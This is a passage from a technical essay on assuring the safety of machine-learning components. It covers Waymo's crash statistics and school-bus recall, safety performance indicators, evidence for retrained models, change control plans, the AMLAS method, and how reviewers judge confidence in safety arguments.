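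Waymo has driven too few miles for a useful comparison of its death rate with that of human drivers. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. A fleet half as deadly would have one or two, and chance could easily account for the difference. Waymo says it can't yet obtain a statistically significant result for fatal crashes, so it counts them together with serious injuries. Its total is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes no deaths and one unchanged system, whereas Waymo's miles come from many software releases.

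Waymo also cites simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its system replaced one of the human drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but it can't reveal crashes that only an automated car would cause.

### Better than a human driver and safe enough

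Waymo uses a safety case to claim that its cars are safe enough. The top-level goal of the safety case is the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo's engineers break the hazards down, set acceptance criteria, and evaluate each new software release against them at three levels: the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the way Waymo operates it. Waymo then uses its crash record to check whether this process works, rather than to make the safety claim itself.

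A fleet's measured improvement over human drivers depends partly on how often the local drivers crash, so a fleet could improve its result by moving to a city with worse drivers. Waymo's cars have similar rates of injury crashes in Phoenix and San Francisco, 0.56 and 0.67 per million miles. These rates are 71% below the human benchmark in Phoenix and 90% below it in San Francisco, because San Francisco's benchmark is more than three times as high.

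Failure-rate targets don't vary by city, but they count different events from crash benchmarks. If Waymo's cars averaged 15 miles per hour, they would have one injury crash in about 100,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is less than a fifth of the human rate, but a hundred times a limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. These results don't conflict, because injury crashes include those that other drivers caused. The limit excludes those crashes but includes dangerous failures that harmed nobody because the road happened to be clear.

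At the same assumed speed, Waymo's cars have driven for about 18 million hours. Supporting the European Union's indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would take 30 million hours, or 450 million miles, without a death for which the system was responsible.

A crash record also covers the whole vehicle. It doesn't give the camera model's miss rate, since the lidar, the map or another driver's braking may have prevented a crash after the model missed an object.

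### The school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such a bus and then drove on while children could still be crossing. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator.

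Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and the software could then classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and needing to move. Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September and traced the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

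The violations continued. In a letter in the investigation file of NHTSA (2025), the Austin school district counted 19 since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about Waymo's software updates. In one of these, a student was still in the road. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), the district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused. When CBS News asked about the federal investigation, Waymo pointed to its fivefold reduction in injury crashes.

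Even if accurate, that average is not enough to answer the question. None of the violations caused a collision, so the crash table doesn't include them. The fault was also systematic, so every car with that release had it. To find its probability per demand, an investigator would have to divide the number of violations by the number of stopped buses the cars encountered, but the recall report doesn't give that second number.

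Human drivers also often pass stopped school buses illegally. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* quotes a district official who put illegal passes by all drivers at a little over 7,000 a year. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the district had given Waymo 25 tickets by March 2026. We don't know whether Waymo's cars are worse at this than people, because nobody has compared how often each encounters a stopped school bus. Even so, the violations show that a claim that the car stays stopped for a school bus was false.

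At least one later case had a different cause, so correcting the prediction software could not have prevented it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, covers an incident in Austin on 12 January. The empty Waymo car stopped correctly and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

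In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. It also reports that most of the incidents came after the date on which Waymo said the correction was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

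### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator would connect events like these to the claim they contradict. UL 4600 introduced the term for automated vehicles. Each indicator belongs to a particular claim in the safety case and compares a measurement from operation with a threshold. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as injury crashes, while leading indicators count warning signs, such as a detector that often loses an object it had detected.

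For the school-bus claim, the indicator could be the share of stops in which the car moves before the bus retracts its arm. Suppose the safety case allows one such violation per 10,000 stops. One violation in the first 3,000 stops would be unremarkable, because a fleet exactly at the limit has a 26% chance of at least one. The chance of three or more is only 0.4%. The team should investigate the first violation anyway, since its cause may recur, and treat the claim as unsupported after the third.

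Reopening a claim should have consequences for the fleet as well as for the document:

1. Restrict the operation that depends on the claim, for example by keeping cars away from bus routes at the start and end of the school day.
2. Find the cause, and look for other claims it undermines. A change in predicting what a bus will do could also affect ambulances.
3. Correct the fault and test the correction on recorded cases in which the old version failed.
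4. Restore the claim only when the new evidence covers the whole hazard, including mistakes by remote assistants.

The team also needs logs that distinguish between types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and four mistakes, of which two are missed dangers and two are needless interventions. A log that records only "four failures" doesn't show how many were missed dangers. They find that an assessor using such a log may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion, even when trying to be conservative.

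Needless interventions are hard to identify even with good logs. If the car brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the result depends on how they model other drivers' behavior.

### Updating confidence during operation

Reviewers usually treat an indicator as all or nothing, so that a breach refutes the claim and good results leave it unchanged. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, adjust the confidence in a claim continuously. They divide it into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r good results and s bad ones,

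belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2), disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2).

Their example is a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before release it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956. They then add some uncertainty in case the test data were poor. In operation, a monitor checks ten images at a time and counts an image as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones.

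Herd, Heinemann and colleagues add the new results to the old, then move part of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the violations in the latest ten images. Without this second step, five violations in ten images would lower the belief only from 0.956 to 0.954. With it, belief falls immediately after a bad run and rises gradually after good ones, as happened in their simulated drives when the detector missed hidden cones.

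The recovery of confidence after a violation is a weakness if the failure is systematic, because good results may mean only that the cause hasn't recurred, not that anyone has removed it. The published monitor counts an image with no cones as a success, so a road without cones raises confidence in the cone detector. With a similar monitor, confidence in a school-bus detector would have recovered over the summer, when few school buses run. The team can avoid this by counting only images that contain cones and by letting a person decide when to close a violation.

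The simulator supplied the right answers, so real cars would also need another way to know which cones the detector missed. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues don't present their score as a Bayesian probability, so an engineer shouldn't enter it in a fault tree. The score seems better suited to deciding when to investigate or retrain.

### What carries over to a retrained model

Retraining can change a model's output for any input, so a retrained model is a new component for the purposes of evidence. Most developers would have almost no service evidence if they discarded the old record after each update, but keeping all of it would count miles driven by earlier models as if the new model had driven them. Waymo's crash comparison pools all its releases, which is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on road safety. Using it as evidence for the latest release requires an argument that this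 release is no worse than the earlier ones.

A new model can perform better on average and still be worse for a particular hazard. Suppose the old model missed 100 of 100,000 test signs and the new one misses 80. It may have corrected 50 of the old misses and introduced 30 new ones. If all 30 new misses, and none of the corrected ones, are on temporary signs at roadworks, the new model is more dangerous there. Training on more data or keeping the same network design doesn't rule this out.

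A direct comparison of the two versions gives a valid bound:

P(new model fails) ≤ P(old model fails) + P(new model fails where the old one succeeded).

If the old model's record supports a limit of one failure in ten million signs, but the team has compared the two models on only 30,000 signs, the second term can be as high as one in 10,000 at 95% confidence, and nearly all the benefit of the old record is lost. The team can lower this limit considerably by running the new model on three million approaches recorded by the fleet and not used for training. If the two models disagree on 300 of them, people need to check only those 300. If the old model was wrong in all 300, the limit on the second term falls to one in a million.

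The recordings can't show how traffic would have reacted to a car that behaved differently. Comparing single components can also miss faults that arise between them. Waymo's new prediction method may well have been more accurate on average, yet it caused dangerous behaviour in combination with an older feature. The team therefore has to compare the whole car's behaviour, in simulation and then on the road.

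*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) calculates how the old version's miles count towards the new version when the team is only partly confident that the new one is no worse. With complete confidence, every safe mile by the old version counts for both. With less confidence, more of those miles raise both the probability that the two versions meet their limits and the probability that only the old one does, because they rule out a bad old version but not a bad successor.

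Suppose the team is certain that the old version fails at most once in ten million hours, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, but knows nothing else about the new one. This prior matches the earlier example of conservative Bayesian inference, so the new version would still need 830,000 failure-free hours of its own to support a limit of one failure in a million hours.

Each update can also be released in stages, but this reveals a fault only if the first cars encounter the situations that trigger it. Waymo deployed its August release broadly nearly a month after the release date, and the first known school-bus case came a week later. Either the early cars met too few stopped buses, or nobody recognised the fault. A team could end each stage after a set number of encounters with school buses, roadworks and emergency vehicles, instead of after a set number of miles.

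### Change control plans

Regulators differ in how much they check before an update. NHTSA doesn't approve driving software before release, so Waymo could install both the faulty version and the correction without permission. It filed its recall report afterwards. In aviation, the draft industry standard covers only models that stay fixed in service, so an applicant who retrains a model has to go back to the authority. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) finds that guidance for the period after deployment remains vague and depends largely on developers and operators.

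The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, allows an arrangement between these two. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a law change in December 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. Under the agency's guidance for devices with AI, finalised in December 2024, a plan should have three parts.

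- A description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the FDA to assess them. The device must keep its intended use.
- A modification protocol, which states how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release the update. It includes the results the new version has to achieve.
- An impact assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of how the changes affect one another.

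Suppose a model finds signs of stroke in brain scans. The plan might allow retraining on images from new makes of scanner if the new version still finds at least 90% of strokes on each make. If it finds 95% overall but only 80% on one make, the manufacturer doesn't release it. Changing the model to look for tumours as well would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

Setting the pass mark in advance prevents the manufacturer from choosing a test that suits the result. The plan still has to guard against gradual decline. If each update may be one percentage point worse than the version before, ten updates could lower the detection rate from 95% to 85% without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the one the FDA first authorised prevents this. The manufacturer also needs fresh test cases from time to time, because a model repeatedly adjusted to pass the same test may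 perform poorly on other cases.

A similar plan could work for a car's perception model, with separate pass marks for conditions such as night and fog. It would have been less likely to prevent the school-bus failures, because whoever wrote it would have had to foresee that predicting the bus's movements better could make a stopped car drive on.

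## Assembling the argument and reviewing it

By the time a team writes its safety case, it may have a fault tree, a test report, a monitor design and a plan for updates, often from four different groups of engineers. The team can combine these into one argument using AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages and provides an argument pattern for each. An argument pattern is a diagram in goal structuring notation with blanks for the project's details.

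### The six stages of AMLAS

Their worked example is a camera component that detects stop signs.

| Stage | What the team argues | Where a number enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component's safety requirements follow from the hazards of the whole car | The permitted number of missed signs becomes a requirement per image |
| 2. Requirements | The requirements on the model express the same thing in machine-learning terms | A threshold on a performance metric |
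| 3. Data | The data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete | Only counts, such as images per condition |
| 4. Learning | The type of model and the training method suit the requirements | Internal test results, for choosing between candidates |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data its developers never used | The measured result, for comparison with the threshold |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets them on the car's own computer and in use | The same tests again, and limits for monitoring |

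In stage 1, the team decides how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. It then estimates how many signs the car passes in that distance and how many images of each sign the component must get right for the car to stop comfortably. Paterson and colleagues arrive at a requirement of correct detection in 95% of the images in which a stop sign on the car's path is within 80 metres. They also allow false detections in fewer than 1% of images and a position error of no more than 1.2 metres. A component could meet the 95% requirement while missing every image of one sign in twenty, and they don't give figures for the steps in between, so a reader can't check whether 95% is strict enough.

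Stage 2 turns these requirements into something developers can train and test against. Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects missed signs and false or badly placed detections, and require at least 0.90. The score averages over many settings of the detector's threshold, but the car uses only one, so two detectors that both score 0.90 can miss different shares of the signs. The team therefore has to show separately that a model with this score meets all three original requirements. A simpler approach would be to keep the miss rate and the false-detection rate as requirements and use the combined score only to compare candidates.

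The model must also reach 0.90 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign. Stage 3 requires data for every viable combination of these conditions. With three or four levels for each condition, there are up to 1,728 combinations. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5% takes 59 signs without a miss, so testing all 1,728 combinations to that modest standard would take about 102,000 signs.

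The measured result appears in stage 5 and is easy to misuse. Paterson and colleagues want verification data gathered with an "adversarial mindset", so the data contain a larger share of difficult cases than occurs on the road. This helps find weaknesses, but the resulting error rate doesn't estimate the error rate in service. The earlier detector that missed 0.15% of signs on roads with 1% fog would miss 1.6% on a verification set with 30% fog. The verification result overstates the error rate here because the engineers correctly guessed which conditions cause more errors. It could understate the rate if the model often failed in conditions they considered easy. A team that needs a failure rate should keep a separate test set that follows the operational profile.

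Stage 6 deals with changes between the laboratory and the vehicle. In the example, the car's computer needs a smaller version of the model that stores its learned numbers less precisely, so the team has to repeat the verification on that computer. A team may also have to return to stage 1 because of what it learns once the system is in use. In an application of AMLAS to a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, the original analysis missed a hazard that emerged during deployment. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

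Other teams have applied AMLAS to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, to automatic braking for pedestrians and to wildfire alerts. The method sets out what a team has to argue and which documents belong where, but not how strict the thresholds should be. Paterson and colleagues list defining precise safety metrics as an open question.

### Meeting a target and reducing the risk further

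Kläs and colleagues organise the argument around two claims about risk, and a safety case needs both. The first is that the component meets a numerical target at a stated confidence level. The second is that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, meaning the team has taken every safety measure whose benefit justifies its cost.

One example is a driverless vehicle in a warehouse that has to recognise when a person is letting it go first. The dangerous error is detecting a signal that nobody gave. The target might allow this error in one case out of 1,000. The team could derive that figure by requiring the vehicle to be at least as safe as a forklift with a human driver.

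A component can still be unsafe after a team has reduced its risk as far as practicable. Kläs and colleagues point out that a state-of-the-art recogniser might get one stop sign in 200 wrong. If nobody can reasonably do better, the risk is as low as practicable, but a car relying on this recogniser alone would regularly ignore other people's right of way.

Meeting the target isn't enough if practicable measures would reduce the risk further. Suppose the warehouse vehicle's test supports a claimed error rate of one in 1,000, and a week of correcting labels would halve that rate. A team that stops at the target leaves people exposed to a risk that a week's work would have removed. The claim that all practicable measures have been taken also becomes more demanding as technology improves, even if the target stays fixed.

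A safety case needs different evidence to show that developers worked through the available measures and that the final model meets its target failure rate. Results from building and analysing the model can support only the first claim, because developers use each result to improve the model. The final test can support the second, but it doesn't show whether the team overlooked an easy improvement. Good development practice can't replace the test because nobody knows how much most measures reduce the failure rate. For example, nobody can say what failure rate follows from a given level of neuron coverage, a measure of how much of a network the tests activate.

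Most of the evidence from the first four stages of AMLAS therefore belongs under the claim about practicable measures. That claim is weak because the developer is the first to interpret the word "reasonably". Kläs and colleagues suggest tracking what each measure achieves and stopping when further effort brings little improvement. A reviewer can check this if the team also lists the measures it rejected, with the expected cost and benefit of each.

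### An argument for the runway-sign detector

Pai derived requirements for his taxiing example but published no test results, so the recordings in the argument below are hypothetical. The top claim is that the alert malfunctions no more than once in 1,000 flight hours at the listed airports and in the listed weather, and that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
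|---|---|---|
| A. A malfunction of the alert has only a minor effect | Hazard assessment | The pilots keep looking for signs themselves |
| B. The learned component overlooks at most 2 signs in 10,000 | 15,000 separate recorded approaches, with every sign confirmed | The recordings contain the same mix of signs, weather and speeds as service |
| C. The component causes a false alert on at most one flight in 2,500 | Complete taxi recordings from 7,500 flights, without a false alert | The recordings also represent taxiways without signs |
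| D. The camera, controller and cockpit warning stay within their own limits | Hardware failure data, and development records for the software | The system detects a dirty or misaligned camera |
| E. The system tells the crew when it is outside its operational design domain | Tests of the checks on position, speed and visibility | Conditions that these checks can't detect are rare |
| F. The team has taken every reasonably practicable measure | Development log and list of rejected measures | The estimates of cost and benefit are honest |

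The rates have to add up to the limit for the whole alert. Missed signs account for 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, a tenth of the total. Claim C accounts for another tenth, since one false alert in 2,500 four-hour flights is also 10⁻⁴ per flight hour. That leaves 8 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour for everything in claim D.

Claim C needs its own allowance because Pai allocates the component's whole budget to missed signs. The same recordings can support both claims, since 7,500 flights with two signs each provide 15,000 approaches to a sign and, at 15 minutes of taxiing per flight, about 1,900 hours of video. If each claim holds with 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence.

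Pai's limit of one missed image in ten doesn't appear in the argument, because the recordings test whole approaches.

The next step is to look for defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. These three seem the most serious for this argument.

- The recordings may show the same signs again and again. If 15,000 approaches pass only 300 different signs, 50 times each, the team has tested just 300 signs for worn paint or an unusual design. At 95% confidence, as many as 1% of other signs could be ones that the component always misses, which is 50 times the limit. The team can answer this by restricting the system to airports whose signs it has recorded, and adding airports as it records them.
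- Pilots may come to rely on the alert and stop looking for signs, which would undermine claim A. If the effect of a malfunction became major instead of minor, the limit would be a hundred times stricter, and the test would need 1.5 million approaches. Studies of crews in a simulator could partly answer this before release, and cockpit observations could do so afterwards.
- A correct detection can still cause a false alert. The component may accurately report a No Entry sign that applies to a different taxiway.

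The last of these is an example of what *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes as accurate but hazardous output. The paper's example is a lane-keeping system that accurately follows markings the road authority has removed but that are still faintly visible. A test that compares outputs with labels counts such cases as successes. The team should therefore score each of the sign detector's alerts by whether the aircraft was about to enter a prohibited area.

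### How the argument changes with the target

The sign detector has a lenient target because a crew and an ordinary lookout back it up. Stricter targets shift the argument from the model to the architecture. The figures in the next table come from the examples in earlier sections.

| Target per hour | Claim about the model | Claim about the architecture | Evidence | Assumption that carries most weight |
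|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | It stays within its share of the limit, such as 2 overlooked signs in 10,000 | The crew also watches for signs, and the other equipment stays within its share | 15,000 separate approaches without an overlooked sign; hardware failure data | The recordings represent service |
| One in a million | It makes a dangerous error at most once in 10,000 hours | A separate safeguard misses at most one in 100 of those errors | 30,000 hours without a dangerous error; for the safeguard, strict verification of a simple monitor, or tests combined with a justified limit on how often it fails together with the model | The safeguard works in the conditions in which the model errs |
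| One in a billion | Little or no numerical credit | Conventional equipment prevents the accident whatever the model does | Development to the highest assurance level and hardware analysis for that equipment; analysis showing that the model can't mislead or override it | The equipment shares no sensor, power supply or mistaken requirement with the model |

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a runway detector that falls between the top two rows. The detector is allowed to miss the runway on at most one approach in 10,000, at assurance level C, and conventional safety layers monitor and limit its output. According to the paper, this reduces the problem to following the right development process and computing the model's failure probability over the operational design domain. That is harder than it sounds, because supporting the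 limit at 95% confidence takes 30,000 representative landing approaches without a failure, or nearly 14 years of flying for one aircraft that lands six times a day. The team also needs to show that the safety layers work when the model is wrong.

In the middle row, the team can't test the safeguard by waiting for the model to err, because that would take 3 million hours. If the target is one in a billion and the model errs once in 10,000 hours, the safeguard may miss only one error in 100,000. Testing this directly would take 300,000 real errors, or 3 billion hours. If the team instead argues that a simple safeguard has no faults at all, it has to be 99.999% sure of this, which would be very hard for any review to justify.

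The approach in the bottom row therefore works only when conventional equipment can do the protective part of the job. A position check can do this for the drone with a learned route planner, but no check that simple can do it for a model that reads traffic lights.

### Defeaters and confidence in the argument

A safety case can reach the wrong conclusion even when its calculation and test report are correct, if the argument connects them wrongly. Reviewers therefore need a way to judge how much confidence to place in the argument.

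The word "confidence" causes confusion because people use it for a neural network's output score, the confidence level of a statistical test and an assessor's belief in a claim. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* notes that safety engineers and machine-learning specialists often define the same probabilistic terms differently. For this reason, Pai avoids calling two quantities in his sample-size formula "confidence" and "accuracy", although machine-learning authors commonly do.

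Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developed an approach to assurance cases centred on this kind of confidence. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) explains that existing safety cases had worked well for traditional systems but worked poorly for autonomous systems based on machine learning. The approach requires the supporting claims in each step to guarantee the claim above them wherever possible. The team must also search systematically for defeaters and record each one with its answer.

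To bring evidence into the argument, the team first makes a measured claim, which covers only what it observed, such as "the component confirmed the sign on all 15,000 recorded approaches". It then makes a useful claim about what this means for safety, such as "the component overlooks at most 2 signs in 10,000 in service". Most of the difficulty is in justifying the step from the first claim to the second. A "sideclaim" lists the conditions under which this step is valid, for example that the labels are correct and that the aircraft runs the version of the model the team tested.

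The approach includes a way to judge how well a test separates a true claim from a false one, using a formula such as

log [P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)].

A detector that overlooks one sign in 100,000 has an 86% chance of confirming the sign on all 15,000 approaches. A detector at the limit has a 5% chance. The better detector is about 17 times as likely to produce this result, so the test distinguishes the two fairly well. If the team had recorded only clean signs on sunny days, both detectors might pass almost every time. The ratio would then be close to 1 and its logarithm close to zero, however many approaches the team recorded.

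The team must defeat each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt that poses negligible risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to a claim that monitoring detects every new kind of cyberattack within a day. For illustration, it assumes that one doubt remains, about how quickly the monitoring works rather than whether it works, and treats that doubt as minor. It leaves practitioners to decide what risk counts as negligible. A team should set that threshold before it knows which doubts will remain, because people tend to underestimate a doubt when it is the last obstacle to release.

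### Attempts to calculate confidence

Several researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. An assessor usually gives each piece of evidence a number, and a formula combines these numbers up through the argument to the top claim.

A Bayesian network can show how doubts interact. Suppose that, before the test, an assessor gives the sign detector an even chance of meeting its limit and is 90% sure that the program scoring the test works. Assume for simplicity that a detector that meets the limit always passes. One that doesn't has a 5% chance of passing if the scoring program works, and always passes if the program is broken.

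| | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|
| No doubt about the scoring program | 95% |
| 10% doubt about the scoring program | 87% |
| The same doubt, with an endlessly long test | 91% |

The team would gain more from checking the scoring program than from recording more approaches, and that conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The 87% figure, however, depends on the assessor's starting probability, which nobody measured. Starting from 80% instead of an even chance would give 97%.

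Herd, Heinemann and colleagues used subjective logic to update confidence during operation. Unlike a single probability, subjective logic lets an assessor distinguish between having no evidence and having evidence on both sides. Many other proposals use Dempster–Shafer theory, an older framework that also leaves part of the belief uncommitted when evidence is lacking.

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined whether twelve proposed methods give trustworthy answers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or one of its relatives, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the published examples where they could, then varied them to see whether the results stayed plausible. For nine of the twelve methods, some variations gave implausible results.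 The proposers usually supported their methods with an example that gave a plausible result, rather than with a controlled experiment or a historical study.

Averaging confidence across hazards can hide one that nobody has controlled. Suppose a safety case gives ten hazards equal weight, and the team has controlled nine of them completely but done nothing about the tenth. The average confidence is 90%. A reviewer reading the case would reject it, but a manager who saw only the average might not.

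Graydon and Holloway conclude that such techniques need more validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for approving a critical system. A single counterexample doesn't prove a method useless, and they accept that an imperfect method might still do better on average than the alternatives, but they hold that its proposers must show that it does.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) reply with a method that they say avoids these counterexamples. They also abandon most uses of their earlier method, which multiplied the confidence in the supporting claims or added up the doubts. With twenty claims at 95% each, multiplying gives 36% confidence, and adding up the doubts leaves none. Almost any large argument would score very low this way, whether good or bad.

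The new method takes into account why an argument contains several supporting claims. If testing and code analysis each remove doubts that the other leaves, together they can justify more confidence than either does alone. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the calculation only after reviewers have checked the logic and dealt with the defeaters, so an uncontrolled hazard should stop the case before anyone does the calculation. They recommend the method for comparing costs with confidence and for finding weak parts of an argument.

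This restriction is sensible and answers much of the criticism. But avoiding known counterexamples is weaker evidence than the experiments and historical studies that Graydon and Holloway asked for, and the inputs are still judgements. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the danger of relying on numbers, citing the Challenger space shuttle, whose managers relied on risk figures while engineers had serious doubts about the seals in cold weather. Their example of the opposite danger is the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which officials read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. A number might have exposed the misunderstanding.

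A safety case for a learned component needs to keep the component's error probability separate from the assessor's confidence in the claim. The error rate, "at most 2 signs in 10,000", is part of the claim, and an engineer can use it in a fault tree. An assessor's 90% belief in that claim is a judgement about the argument. It belongs in the decision on whether to approve the system, where the 10% chance that the claim is false may matter more than the 2 in 10,000.

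### Warning signs for a reviewer

After the 2006 Nimrod crash, Charles Haddon-Cave warned that a safety case can merely confirm its writers' expectations. He found that the people responsible for the Nimrod's case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for more than thirty years, and that they had treated the case as paperwork. High test accuracy or millions of uneventful miles could encourage the same attitude towards a learned component. One precaution is to give someone outside the project the time and authority to write defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) before reading the team's answers.

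A reviewer can expose many weak arguments with a few direct questions.

- The case quotes test accuracy as a failure rate. Ask what the component was wrong about, and out of how many of what. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, quotes George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania as saying that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97%, while safety-critical systems need error rates like 10⁻⁹. Even that comparison needs units, since one figure usually counts images and the other usually counts hours.
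- The case counts images as independent trials. Ask how many separate approaches, places and days they come from. The 26,393 images in Pai's sample-size calculation could come from only 2,200 approaches.
- The case multiplies probabilities without arguing for independence. Ask how often the second channel fails when the first has already failed, and how the team knows. "They use different software" doesn't answer this if both look through the same fog.
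- The case reaches its target by arithmetic alone. Ask which observation would have come out differently if the claim were false. Raising a miss rate of 4% to the sixth power gives an impressive result for a train with six cameras, but nobody has observed all six cameras failing together as rarely as that.
- The failure rate has no operational profile. Ask how often each condition occurs in service and who measured it. A set of deliberately difficult images can't answer this, and neither can a set balanced by type of sign.
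- The final model passed without a failure. Ask how many earlier versions failed the same test, and whether anyone used its results to choose or retrain the model.
- The fault tree gives the model a failure probability of zero. Ask what happens when the model is wrong.
- The severity rating depends on a person noticing the failure. Ask what that person will be doing after a year in which the system was nearly always right.
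- The tested model isn't quite the installed one. Ask for results from the final version on the vehicle's own computer.
- The case lists no unresolved defeaters. Ask who tried to show that the top claim was false, how long they spent on it, and what the team changed as a result.
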